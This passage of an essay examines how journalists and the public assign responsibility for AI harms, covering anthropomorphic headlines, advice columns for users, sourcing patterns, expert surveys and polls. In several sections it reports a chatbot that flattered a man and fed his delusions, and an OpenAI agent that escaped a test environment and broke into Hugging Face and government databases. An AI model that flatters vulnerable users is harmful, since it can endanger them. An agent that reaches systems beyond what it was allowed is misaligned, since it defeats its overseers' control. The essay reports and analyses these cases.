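| AI | 50 | 49 |
| Patients | 43 | 42 |

On average, the wording made almost no difference. The researchers note that averages are a poor guide here because many students chose 0, 50 or 100. They therefore used a statistical model for ordered ratings that also accounted for how much experience students said they had with AI.

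In that analysis, students with little AI experience held the AI more responsible after reading the agent version (p = 0.032), while experienced students did not. The agent version also made students hold the company less responsible, but mainly those with more experience. These results fit badly with the press critics' theory that the same reader shifts blame from the company to the machine, because the two changes showed up mostly in different people. Ratings of the patients did not change.

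The sample is small for an analysis that depends on differences between subgroups, and most of the students rated their own experience as very low. The story was also a mild test, because both versions reminded students of the company by naming Health A.I. and ending with families preparing to sue it. A headline that leaves the developer out might have a larger effect. However, Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, gave 529 people news stories with either human or computational metaphors, and the type of metaphor made no difference to how much of a mind they ascribed to large language models.

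### The chatbot that "admitted" it

In July 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* sent subscribers a notification saying that ChatGPT had "admitted to fueling a man's delusions" in "a stunning moment of self reflection". The man was Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old on the autism spectrum, who had come to believe during long exchanges with the chatbot that he had found a way to travel faster than light. When he showed signs of distress, ChatGPT told him he was fine. He was in hospital several times with manic episodes.

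The writer Parker Molloy attacked the notification the next day in *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings* (2025). Molloy explains that Irwin's mother typed "please self-report what went wrong" and ChatGPT produced text that read like an apology. Molloy argues that this was not an admission, since the model was generating text to suit a prompt, and that the notification made a "remorseful character" out of a product that OpenAI had built and released.

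The strongest point in this argument is that the prompt assumed something had gone wrong, so it was unsurprising that the reply agreed. The reply may have described the conversation fairly, but it was not evidence of remorse or of what OpenAI's staff had known.

Molloy credits the reporter, Julie Jargon, with establishing in the article that OpenAI had identified one of its models as "overly flattering or agreeable" in April and had begun to undo the change, a month before Irwin's harmful conversations. Jargon also quoted Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee, who said that companies had traded off work on this problem "against shipping new models". A coder reading the whole article would have found plenty of structural attribution, but subscribers who read only the notification would have learned only about a chatbot and a man with delusions.

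Molloy suggests better headlines, including "OpenAI Knew Its AI Was Dangerous, Kept It Running Anyway". This one rightly makes the company the subject, but it is somewhat stronger than the facts Molloy cites. Knowing that a model flatters people is not the same as knowing that it is dangerous, and Brundage was speaking about other companies as well as OpenAI.

Reports of apologies are a particular problem because an apology seems to show who is taking responsibility. Earlier the same month, NBC News reported that the chatbot Grok "issues apology" for antisemitic posts. Molloy objects that the apology came from xAI, the company that runs Grok, and suggests "Musk's AI Company Apologizes After Chatbot Posts Hitler Praise" instead.

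Tech Policy Press' *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* describes a later case, an apology signed by Grok for images it had generated. The chatbot produced the apology after a user asked for a "heartfelt apology". It did not come from anyone at xAI, though it included a line saying that xAI was reviewing the matter. A reader could easily take this output for a promise by the company, the reverse of the NBC case, where the chatbot got credit for a company's statement. Both errors leave readers with a wrong idea of what the developer has committed to do.

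### "Going rogue"

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had got out of a closed environment during a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In many headlines, news outlets said the agent had gone "rogue".

*Scientific American* published two articles about the Hugging Face hack on 22 July. One was headlined *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026). The other, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), noted that "rogue" suggests an agent that rebelled or turned malicious. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said in that article that the agent had done neither. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," Woodward said, although it did so by cheating.

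Saying that an AI agent "went rogue" partly excuses its developer, because it likens the agent to an employee who defied an employer. But if the agent was pursuing its assigned task in a way nobody intended, the people to question are those who set the task and built the test environment.

Two weeks later, The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026) had the subtitle "Have we lost control?" and described OpenAI technology as having "a mind of its own". The "we" is odd, because OpenAI was running the test and most readers had never had any control.

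In September, OpenAI reported more incidents, in which agents had accessed outside databases, including some belonging to the American and Australian governments. In *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, the journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) argued that the word "rogue" excused the company, because nothing appeared to have restricted the agents from doing this, so they had no rule to break. His evidence was fairly weak at that point, since he inferred this from a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a review of how agents used the internet. A month later, in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, he wrote that reporting and research had since shown that the agents in the Hugging Face case were "not properly restricted" either.

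This is more compatible with describing the event as an escape than Higgins suggests, since an animal that gets through a hole in a fence has still escaped. But OpenAI was responsible for the containment either way, and the word "rogue" draws attention away from that responsibility.

Higgins also complains that the coverage caused panic about powerful AI, and Davis (2026), in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, warns fellow journalists that human terms can exaggerate the threat. These complaints are hard to reconcile with the idea that agentic wording protects developers, because readers who are frightened of an uncontrollable machine may well want stricter laws for the company that made it. Commentators also turned their attention to the companies despite the talk of rogue agents. The standfirst of Galbraith's *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine* (2026), in Salon, asks whether the companies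 that warn about these risks should be the ones to handle them.

### Advice to reporters

In a post that September, the Associated Press, whose stylebook many American newsrooms follow, said that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand". It told journalists to avoid language that gives these systems human characteristics.

*AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026), an advice column by Anika Collier Navaroli in Columbia Journalism Review, discusses what to write instead. Navaroli passes on the Associated Press's suggestion that reporters explain what a system does and how well, who built it and whom it could affect. She also recommends asking people who understand the technology, and points readers to critics of AI such as the linguist Emily M. Bender. In her view, reporters who borrow companies' language that makes AI sound human help hide the flaws that people designed into the systems.

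Navaroli's own comparison is with a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi because the password was only a surname and a room number. Nobody would say that the child had escaped containment. The comparison removes the sinister motive but keeps the verbs of action, because the child still worked out the password, connected and started a game.

Bender and Inie (2026) go further in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, advising writers to describe systems by what people build or use them to do, and to assign agency to the people using a system rather than to the system. This works well for the Hugging Face incident, because the people using the agent were OpenAI's own staff. It could work badly for Jacob Irwin's case, because Irwin was the one using ChatGPT. A reporter who applied the rule mechanically might write that a man used a chatbot to convince himself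 he could beat the speed of light. That wording doesn't attribute a mind to the chatbot, but it puts the burden on the user. To avoid this, the reporter has to remember that the rule also covers the people who build systems.

### When the machine did do it

People who work for AI developers disliked the Associated Press's post, and *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) collected their replies for Futurism. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style book should make confident claims about metaphysics. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, noted that the agency's own film review described a fictional robot as mourning and loving. "We routinely use mentalistic language without literal commitment," he wrote. Dean Ball of OpenAI insisted that AI systems clearly think, and that a definition of thinking is faulty if it excludes something that can solve Millennium Problems,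 a famous set of mathematical questions, on its own.

All three work for an employer that profits when its products seem intelligent, but that doesn't make them wrong. Shevlin's point is hard to dispute as a description of ordinary English, and Stone's result is at least consistent with it. But Shevlin's point doesn't justify the *Journal*'s notification. A reader can take "understands" loosely without being misled about much, whereas "admitted" implies that somebody has owned up.

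Reporters can also describe what an AI agent did without deciding whether it has a mind. Agents now carry out long tasks without a person choosing each step, and as far as public accounts show, nobody at OpenAI decided to break into Hugging Face. "The agent broke into Hugging Face" is therefore the most accurate wording. "OpenAI hacked Hugging Face" would wrongly suggest a plan, and "a breach occurred during testing" would leave out who did it. A break-in that the developer neither ordered nor expected seems to be an independent action, although Higgins writes that AI cannot "take independent actions". Wording that names the agent will be accurate more often as people give agents longer tasks.

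Such a sentence leaves out the people responsible, but there is usually room to include them. Reporters have long done this with dog bites, writing that the dog bit the postman and that the owner had left the gate open. They could also write that an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face after getting out of a test environment that OpenAI had failed to secure. Molloy's headline about Grok has the same form, attributing the apology to the company and the posts to the chatbot. Cameron's headline comes close, since OpenAI "admits" something in it, and a company can be held to an admission.

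Researchers would learn more from counting the articles that describe a developer's decisions than from counting verbs. In Nguyen and Wischnewski's sample, 742 articles presented a model as an agent, but many of them may also have described what its developer had decided, and those articles would give readers little reason to forget the company.

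## Why reporters turn findings into advice for users

In *Fact check*, written for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, Walter and Muros (2025) reported that a network of pro-Russian websites was apparently misleading chatbots with false, AI-generated stories. People built those websites, and developers decide which sources their chatbots rely on. But Walter and Muros next ask, "How can users protect themselves?", and their headline is about how "I" can spot a chatbot's errors.

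Turning findings into advice for users is a form of service journalism, which tells readers what to do themselves. Newsrooms have long produced it about money, health and housework, and they now produce it about AI research. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 found that 26 leading models hallucinated, or presented false statements as fact, at rates of 22% to 94%, depending on the test and the use. A column on the aggregator QOSHE, *How To Fact Check AI, According To Tech Experts* (2026), cites these figures and offers fact-checking tips and a section on using AI responsibly.

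General coverage of AI seldom assigns responsibility to individuals, so articles that turn safety findings into advice for users need an explanation. Several explanations are plausible, but researchers have mostly counted sources or asked journalists about their work in general, which gives only indirect evidence of why a reporter chose to offer tips instead of calling on the developer to act.

### Readers can act on it today

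Advice can reach readers who are already using chatbots, while a new law can take years. Some of the health reporters who spoke to Bratton and colleagues saw adding advice as a duty. Megan Griffith-Greene, who edits the service desk at the *Philadelphia Inquirer*, makes a similar case in the American Press Institute's *Why the Philadelphia Inquirer is investing in service journalism*. Her newspaper expanded the desk in March 2020 because people needed to know the pandemic rules and how to stay safe.

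Readers also look for practical information. *From Hype to Reality* (Fermiano and Goerg, 2025), written for the Pulitzer Center, which supports journalism, examined Google searches about AI. Most people wanted to find AI tools and learn how to use them in daily life, and searches for the benefits of AI far outnumbered searches for its harms. Editors who see such figures have a good reason to commission a guide.

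Publishing advice can also make money. In the late 2010s, Digiday's *'It's new territory'* reported that how-to articles were among the *New York Times*'s most effective at winning new subscribers. The newspaper's advice section, Smarter Living, reached 22 million people in a year, according to Digiday's *'No one else is doing that'*. The newsletter Productivity, Without Privilege, whose writer used to work at the *Times*, describes a less attractive version, in which publications add affiliate links to advice and earn a commission on what readers buy. A publication that earns money this way probably prefers advice on using a chatbot safely to advice against using one yet.

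This is the best-supported explanation, although the commercial figures are old and don't concern AI. It also explains why critics of the technology industry give tips. Voitl and Roth (2026) wrote *Frame-Checking Generative AI’s Role in Transmitting News* for Project Censored, an American group that criticises corporate media. They want journalists to pay more attention to the harm that AI systems do. Yet when they discuss what can be done about AI overviews, the summaries that search engines put above their results, they first tell readers to avoid the overviews, change their browser settings or switch browsers.

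Voitl and Roth start with tips without needing persuasion from a technology company. They admit that these steps keep readers "lodged in a consumer role" and go on to recommend working with digital rights groups.

### Desks organised around products

A consumer-technology reporter normally explains what a new product does, whether to buy it and how to use it. When a study finds a fault in the product, the easiest article to write is another guide to using it.

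There is good evidence that product news dominates AI coverage. In a Reuters Institute study of British news from 2018, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen found that nearly 60% of articles on AI were tied to companies' products, initiatives or announcements. Nielsen reports in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that a Canadian team found the press covered AI more as business than as science or technology.

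Journalists describe much the same pattern today. In Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, Marisa Porto of the University of North Carolina says that companies constantly generate coverage by releasing models and features, but that follow-up on whether the releases worked is missing. Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* reports that at a conference in March 2026, Joanna Kao of the Pulitzer Center made the same complaint about companies' announcements.

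This evidence doesn't establish that a reporter's desk determines which remedy a story recommends. Testing that would require comparing how the science, politics and consumer desks of the same newspaper covered the same finding. The German television journalist Svea Eckert is studying how newsroom routines and the boundaries between departments affect AI reporting, but her fellowship runs until January 2027, according to Stiftung Mercator's *Svea Eckert*.

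Some technology reporters don't fit the pattern. Hayden Field covers AI for The Verge, a site that also reviews gadgets. In an interview excerpted in *What’s driving AI coverage for Fields of The Verge* (Roush, 2025), she says she compares what companies promise with what they deliver, and increasingly writes about state legislation. A reporter who works this way will tend to treat a chatbot's error as a promise the company broke.

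### Who gets quoted

Companies might also influence which remedies articles suggest, because they supply many of the people reporters quote. In the British study, a third of the distinct sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. Brennen and his co-authors concluded that the coverage presented AI mainly as a private commercial matter. Readers who think of AI that way may expect instructions for using it rather than laws about it.

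In a more recent count, *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) found that a larger share, 67%, of the people quoted in *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024 worked for commercial technology companies. Barakat did the study for the New Protagonist Network, a project on whose voices shape the public's view of AI. She adds in *Selective Perspectives* that only 6% of those quoted came from civil society organisations. She also noticed that the newspaper called company insiders "AI experts" but introduced a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert".

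These counts don't show that industry's share doubled between 2018 and 2024, because the British team counted distinct sources across six outlets, while Barakat counted people in one newspaper over three months. A quotation also isn't necessarily favourable to the person quoted. A company spokesperson who answers an accusation adds to the count of industry voices, though the article may be entirely critical.

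*Disappointment or hype?* comes closer to measuring how sources affect a story. It covers 208 articles published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Coders recorded whether each article emphasised the benefits or the costs of AI, and whether the people it cited had a stake in the product discussed. University researchers describing their own system counted as having a stake.

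| People cited | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody with a stake | 41 | 12% | 71% |

These differences are large, but a reporter who sets out to write an enthusiastic article may choose enthusiastic sources. Journalists can also disagree with their sources. Of the articles that cited only people with a stake, 38% in the *New York Times* still emphasised drawbacks because the reporters supplied the criticism themselves, compared with only 7% in the *Wall Street Journal*.

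The coverage as a whole was more critical than the 2018 study suggests. More than half of the articles mentioned AI's shortcomings, and 27% raised concerns about power, regulation and oversight. The study by Magalhães and Smit, which ran to September 2023, also found more criticism than people usually assume, according to the University of Manchester. But the American articles all predate ChatGPT, so they aren't evidence that reporters became more critical after Barakat's count.

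All these studies count who speaks in the news, so they don't show why a reporter chose a particular remedy. A reporter may quote a company's engineer on how a model works, then add tips for users without asking anybody. Industry speakers in the Austrian sample placed no more responsibility on individuals than scientists did, so quoting more companies need not produce more advice for users.

### "Check important info"

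Companies also give users advice directly. ChatGPT has long displayed a warning under its message box that it can make mistakes, with the advice to "check important info". A reporter looking for a remedy can repeat that advice. The warning requires very little of the developer, and it implies that a person who acts on a wrong answer should have checked first.

Companies shape advice in other fields. The Reynolds Center for Business Journalism's *Better consumer finance reporting* (2016) said too many articles on personal finance begin with a press release or survey from a financial company. It recommended that reporters read the fine print instead and check, for example, whether bank customers know they are choosing to pay $35 or more each time they overdraw. Such an article can still help readers, but it also exposes something the company did.

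For AI, though, the evidence that disclaimers produce tips is weak. The tips and disclaimers have similar wording, but "check the answer" is obvious advice for anyone who uses an unreliable source, and a librarian would give it without having seen the disclaimer. The evidence would be stronger if a series of articles quoted the disclaimer, or if reporters said that a company had suggested the tips.

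A warning doesn't necessarily settle who is legally responsible. In June 2026, a Munich court issued a preliminary ruling that Google was liable for false statements in its AI overviews. Voitl and Roth report that the court reasoned that the tool produced its own new statements instead of just displaying links. A reporter who covers an error in an AI overview can now ask about the company's liability as well as the reader's settings.

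### Fear of a lawsuit

A newspaper that says a company negligently released a dangerous product may have to defend that claim in court, but it is unlikely to be sued for suggesting that readers consult a pharmacist. A lawyer or a nervous editor might therefore prefer to publish the advice.

But hardly any evidence supports this explanation. Fermiano and Goerg asked 90 journalists from 32 countries what prevented in-depth reporting on AI in their region. Legal risk was not among the eight main barriers, and none of the respondents who added their own mentioned it. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because a reporter might not consider it a barrier when a newspaper's lawyers change a headline.

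Coverage of psychiatric harm is somewhat hard to reconcile with the idea that legal caution leads reporters to turn findings into advice for users. In that coverage, caution seems to have affected how reporters worded blame more than whom they blamed. However, those reporters usually had a lawsuit to quote, and many countries protect fair reports of court documents. Reporters writing about a research paper lack that protection, though they can attribute the criticism to the researchers.

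### Too little time to read the paper

Reporters complain about lack of time more than almost anything else. Eckert, interviewed for the European Science-Media Hub's *Covering AI* (2026) about her conversations with journalists across German newsrooms, sees "a real tension" between the speed of the news and the time it takes to understand the technology. She also thinks reporters don't ask often enough who is accountable to whom. For *Quality of science journalism in the age of Artificial Intelligence*, Dijkstra, de Jong and Boscolo (2024) interviewed 16 science journalists in Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Spain, who worried that a lack of funding was affecting the quality of reporting.

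Many reporters also lack training. In the Pulitzer Center's survey, 53% of respondents named too few opportunities for training in AI accountability reporting as a barrier, 51% a poor understanding of basic AI concepts, and 40% the apparent complexity of the subject. Respondents volunteered for the survey, and half had never written about AI, so these answers are partly opinions about other people's work. At least some journalists do look at research, since 49% said they got information about AI from academic journals, compared with 31% who used the industry's public relations material.

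Companies publish little about how their systems work, so reading more carefully is not always enough. At the Reuters Institute's conference, Niamh McIntyre of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism said she relies on slowly cultivating sources, often among the low-paid workers who label data and moderate content. Few reporters have time to do that when an article is due the same afternoon.

Lack of time explains shallow coverage well, but it only partly explains why reporters give users tips. A hurried reporter can copy a demand on developers from an abstract as quickly as they can write advice, and several articles about the ten-minute chatbot experiments did repeat the researchers' demand. Time probably matters more when the remedy is technical. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a paper in Harvard's journal on misinformation, discusses two measures developers can take, internal filters and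 systems that retrieve documents for the model to use in its answer. A reporter needs some expertise to ask whether a company has done either properly, but can write "double-check the answer" without any.

### Fighting AI errors with more AI

The *Wall Street Journal* gave readers a tip that goes further. According to Voitl and Roth, the newspaper treated hallucinations as a minor drawback of detailed, neat research and said that a user's best defence was "more AI", for "a round of fact-checking". Their summary is critical and quotes only a few words, and the tip is more sensible than they make it sound. Edge for Scholars, a site for researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, gives nearly the same advice. It tells researchers to paste a whole session into a second one and ask the AI to check it, and says that AI is "pretty good" at finding its own errors.

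The tip can save readers a lot of checking. Suppose a chatbot writes a long report containing 100 factual claims, of which ten are false. A second chatbot flags seven of the false claims and wrongly flags nine true ones. The reader now has 16 claims to look up instead of 100, and can remove most of the errors in about an hour. Readers can do this today at almost no cost.

Three false claims remain, however, and the reader may trust them more because they passed a check. The second chatbot will also miss more errors if it shares the first one's weaknesses. If a network of propaganda websites misled one chatbot, another that searches the same web may well confirm the story. Opening the original document avoids this problem, so the tip works best for deciding what to look up.

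The *Journal*'s tip, as Voitl and Roth describe it, sends readers back to the product that made the mistake. But if a second pass by an AI catches most of the mistakes, the developer could run that pass before showing anyone the answer. A reporter could ask whether the developer does this, how many errors are left afterwards, and why customers should have to do the rest of the checking.

### The case for advice

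Reporters have good reason to keep giving tips. A person who learns from an article that a chatbot can make up a drug dose is safer as soon as they read it, whether or not a law ever passes. Better engineering does not remove the need for this advice, since *New sources of inaccuracy* reports that hallucinations persist even with filters and web search.

Some users also have a duty to check what a chatbot gives them, because anyone who puts their name to a document vouches for its contents. Inforrm (2025), a blog on media law and responsibility, tells writers of research papers not to cite sources they haven't consulted. The rule applies even more strongly to lawyers, whom courts have punished for citing cases that a chatbot made up. Lawyers had a duty to read the cases they cite before chatbots existed, so it would be odd to call reminding them of it an excuse for the developer.

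Journalists also have a duty to check AI output. In 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* published an AI-generated summer reading list that included books that did not exist. One Man & His Blog's *The problem isn't AI, the problem is humans* (2025) quotes Tony Elkins of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, who called it "a human failure by a freelancer, and an organizational failure". The post's title mentions only the human failure, but a newspaper that prints a freelancer's work is also responsible for having somebody check it.

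The argument is weaker for patients and schoolchildren, who have no professional training in the subject and often went to the chatbot for that reason. As Daily Journal's *AI and the problem of plausible answers* points out, a system may state a wrong date or threshold exactly as it states everything else, so the user can't easily spot the error. Even people who know the risk are sometimes misled. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) mentions a reporter covering AI who lost his job over AI-invented quotations in an article about a rogue AI agent.

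Checking also takes time, and Axios notes that it can use up the hours the tool saved. Tips articles seldom need to mention this, because it is the reader who loses the time. Institutions have found other ways to deal with human error than asking the people they serve to supervise. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, note that casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long, and that hospital staff write on a limb before surgery so that the surgeon operates on the right one. They argue that AI's stranger mistakes need new systems of this kind.

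Employers could build such systems for AI. According to a March 2026 paper that Axios cites, service workers failed to check AI-generated material mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. A reporter could advise those workers to be more careful, but their managers are the ones who could give them time to check and notice whether they had.

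## Whom experts and the public hold responsible

In the Austrian news sample, about 7% of the claims about responsibility assigned it to individuals. To judge whether that share is too high or too low, critics need a standard that article counts can't provide. The study of the Tay coverage used its own moral argument as the basis for calling the press biased. Another way to set a standard is to ask people who study AI risks, or the public, whom they hold responsible, and then compare their answers with the coverage.

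### Three rounds of questions for 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, put such questions to 272 experts from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions several times and members see each other's reasons but not names. In September 2025 the experts gave ratings and could explain them in writing. In October and again in November, the researchers showed them the panel's ratings and anonymous comments and let them change their own ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

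Anonymity makes it harder to defer to a famous colleague, and the comments help people who misread a question. But an expert who sees that most of the panel chose 5 may move towards 5 just to fit in, so some of the final agreement could come from the method.

The survey covered 24 risks, from false information and fraud to job losses and weapons. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so 34 to 163 people assessed each one. They scored seven groups' responsibility for each risk from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible"). Developers of general-purpose AI, the kind behind chatbots, had median ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies had medians of 4 to 5 for most. People affected by AI who don't necessarily use it had medians of 2 to 3 for most risks.

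The paper is inconsistent about how much responsibility AI users have. Its results section rates their responsibility as "moderate" (3) at most, but its discussion section includes users among the groups with moderate to high responsibility for many risks. Both sections place users below developers and governments.

Even so, there are reasons not to read too much into the rating for users. Saeri and colleagues defined an AI user as any entity that uses or relies on a system without changing it much, which would include hospitals and banks as well as people using a chatbot at home. Users could also do little about many of the risks, such as competition between developers or the concentration of power, so a low rating was almost inevitable for those.

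The definition of responsibility is a bigger problem because it combined a group's obligation to act, its ability to act and its contribution to the harm, mixing causal with remedial responsibility. A rating of 3 for users might mean that they contribute a lot to a problem but can do little about it, or the reverse. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate these aspects of responsibility.

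### The case for holding users responsible

Some experts thought the panel assigned too little responsibility to users. One complained that most toxic content comes from people "prodding the AI" who "aren't clueless victims". Another compared AI to a knife, arguing that if the law held manufacturers more responsible than attackers, manufacturers would make blunt knives and attackers would switch to clubs.

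The knife comparison fits people who set out to do harm fairly well, but it doesn't help much with patients who rely on a chatbot's advice in good faith. One comment that did apply to ordinary users came from an expert on discrimination, who argued that checking sources and reviewing output are "crucial steps" that developers cannot handle entirely by themselves.

Experts disagreed about who should be responsible for dealing with misinformation. One thought that the panel overestimated what developers of general-purpose AI could technically do about the problem, and wanted organisations that deploy AI, users and communities to take more responsibility, partly through education. Another accepted that individuals are responsible for sharing false stories, but called social media platforms "the best point of intervention" and said the same of AI developers.

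The make-up of the panel may have favoured the second view. Of the experts whose type of employer is known, 45% worked at universities and 24% at other research organisations, compared with 5% in government and 4% at leading AI companies. About 79% came from North America or Europe, and 68% were men. Some had nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues warn that such people may worry about AI more than other experts. Few panel members would have to do the work they assigned to developers. A panel of company engineers would know more about what is feasible but would have a motive to understate it.

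Expert agreement is good evidence on some questions of responsibility, because people who study these systems are well placed to judge whether a developer could have prevented an error or a user could have noticed it. But who should bear the burden of preventing errors is partly a moral question. Saeri and colleagues themselves say that disagreement about responsibility is largely about values and that more data would not resolve it.

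### Americans on misinformation

The public was less inclined to distinguish between companies and users. The Media Insight Project's *The Evolving News Landscape* (2026) asked 1,092 American adults and 1,009 teenagers in February 2026 "how much responsibility" each of eight groups "has for the spread of misinformation about events and important issues". The table shows the percentage who answered "a great deal" or "quite a bit".

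| Group | Everyone | Adults | Teenagers (13–17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 66% | 67% | 54% |
| Social media companies | 55% | 56% | 51% |
| Social media users | 54% | 55% | 49% |
| National news media | 51% | 52% | 44% |
| AI companies | 50% | 51% | 39% |
| AI users | 49% | 49% | 39% |
| Independent creators or influencers | 44% | 44% | 41% |
| Local news media | 35% | 35% | 36% |

AI companies and AI users are effectively tied, since the margin of error is about four percentage points. People who blame users more don't seem to blame companies less. According to the American Press Institute, one of the survey's partners, 58% of Democrats held AI companies responsible and 56% held AI users responsible, compared with 47% and 46% of Republicans. Teenagers gave both groups lower ratings than adults did. When a story blames users, readers may blame developers too, although critics of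 the press often assume that any blame placed on users reduces the developer's share.

The term "AI users" is ambiguous. Some respondents may have pictured a propagandist making fake photographs, and others a grandfather who believed a chatbot. A clearer question would describe what the user did. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes such a question, about someone who seeks advice in a public health emergency, gets false guidelines from an AI system and shares them online. Participants rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by how responsible they are.

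The Media Insight Project asked about the spread of misinformation, which is mainly a question about cause. People can answer differently when asked who should address the problem. An older AP-NORC poll, *The American public views the spread of misinformation as a major problem* (September 2021), asked both questions. Americans were more likely to blame social media companies, their users and politicians for spreading misinformation than to blame the US government, but most thought all four were responsible for addressing it.

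### Other questions, other culprits

A British poll produced a much clearer culprit. After reports that AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during internal tests, as in the Hugging Face case, YouGov asked Britons who should be held most accountable:

- 56% chose the company that built and deployed the system.
- 14% chose the individual researchers or engineers.
- 8% chose the government or regulators.
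- 7% chose the company whose systems the AI had entered.
- 14% did not know.

The poll shows that most Britons hold the company responsible, rather than the AI, when the company is the obvious candidate. It cannot show how they would divide responsibility between a company and its customers, because nobody outside the developer was using these systems. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) found that people assign an AI system a larger causal role when it chose its goal or the means of reaching it. The Hugging Face agent chose its own means, so one might have expected more people to hesitate to blame the company.

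By contrast, the 525 adults in an American survey for *Who is responsible?* (2024) assigned significantly more responsibility to governments and individuals than to corporations, according to *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026). The survey asked about responsibility for governing AI, and the word "governance" may have steered people towards governments, but it doesn't obviously explain why they assigned more responsibility to individuals than to companies.

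Li and colleagues surveyed 960 Americans using scenarios about an imaginary chatbot called Waso. In one, the owner of a dog with diarrhoea asks Waso what to do, and it recommends euthanasia and lists nearby clinics. Many participants wanted users and the public, as well as government and industry, to help address the risks. Participants were widely aware that chatbots make things up, but often unaware of problems that begin with a developer's choices, such as how it collects data. People who see the wrong answer but not the decisions behind it may find it natural to give users some of the responsibility.

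Questions about regulation get more consistent answers:

- Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 American citizens in February and March 2026, and 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans agreed.
- In a Gallup survey, 97% of Americans agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. Just over half (54%) wanted the government to make them, and a similar share wanted companies to create them together.
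- In the YouGov poll, 64% of Britons wanted companies to be legally liable for damage their AI causes, and 61% wanted stricter regulation of testing. Only 24% favoured self-regulation.

People can want a government to act without expecting it to act competently. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026, and The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 67% did not trust the government to regulate AI and 59% did not trust companies. Someone who trusts neither may well check a chatbot's answers personally while still believing that someone else should be responsible for doing so.

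### Bad actors

The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for advocates, gives a quite different picture of public thinking. It looks at "cultural mindsets", the assumptions people take for granted when they reason about a subject. People with one such mindset, "bad actors, not rigged systems", see AI as an objective tool that exists to make life better. They therefore treat any harm as an exception and blame whoever was using the AI, not the company or the market that produced it. They then look for ways to control bad individuals and underestimate the need to regulate the industry.

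In a second mindset, people see AI and humanity as opponents and overlook those who design and run the systems. Headlines about rogue agents can have a similar effect. In a third, people think of AI as a consumer product that some can afford and others can't, which makes it harder to see how a biased system harms people who never bought it.

It seems odd that people who think this way also want companies to be liable and governments to do more. According to the FrameWorks Institute, everyone holds several competing mindsets and uses different ones at different times, which may be part of the explanation. The format of polls may explain more. People who see "the company that built it" listed as a possible answer remember that there is a company, whereas someone chatting about a deepfake may think only of the person who made it. The "bad actor" in this mindset is also more like a fraudster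 than a patient who believed a chatbot.

The guide doesn't show how common each mindset is, and it emphasizes those that hinder advocates' messages. It may therefore exaggerate how much the public blames users. It recommends describing the people involved at every stage, from choosing data to interpreting results. In the institute's survey experiments, this explanation made people less likely to think that AI works without humans. That is only a step towards holding developers responsible, since the people who interpret results include users.

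### Setting ratings against shares of coverage

The experts and the Austrian press ranked the main groups by responsibility in much the same order. About ten times as many claims in the news assigned responsibility to industry and politics together as to individuals. By the experts' standard, this coverage was not obviously skewed towards users. If anything, the American figures on misinformation would suggest that the press names users too rarely.

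Neither comparison can show much more than whether the groups rank in the same order, because a rating and a share are different quantities. Experts can give every group a 5, but one group's share of claims can rise only if another's falls. Suppose they rate developers 5, governments 5 and users 3. The share of claims that users should get then depends on how the ratings are converted. Dividing 3 by the total of 13 suggests 23%. But the scale starts at 1, which means no responsibility, so it makes more sense to subtract 1 from each rating first, which gives 20%. If a reporter has room to name only those who are most responsible, users should get none.

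Survey results may also depend on whether people rank groups or rate each one separately. In March 2026, Verasight's *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* asked 1,000 adults, "Who bears the most responsibility for harmful political content generated by AI systems?" The title is based on the 12% who ranked the platform that carried the content first of four. Another 32% ranked it second, and a person who ranks a platform third may still consider it very responsible. In the Media Insight Project's survey a month earlier, where people could rate each group separately, 55% gave social media companies a great deal or quite a bit of responsibility for misinformation. The subjects differ somewhat, but the format alone could produce most of that gap.

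The share of the public that holds a group responsible also depends on which answers are counted. In October 2023, AP-NORC (2023) asked roughly 1,000 Americans how much responsibility various groups had "to prevent AI-generated false or misleading information in the 2024 presidential elections". 82% said social media companies had "a lot" or "some", but only 52% said "a lot". A critic of the press could choose whichever figure made the coverage look worse.

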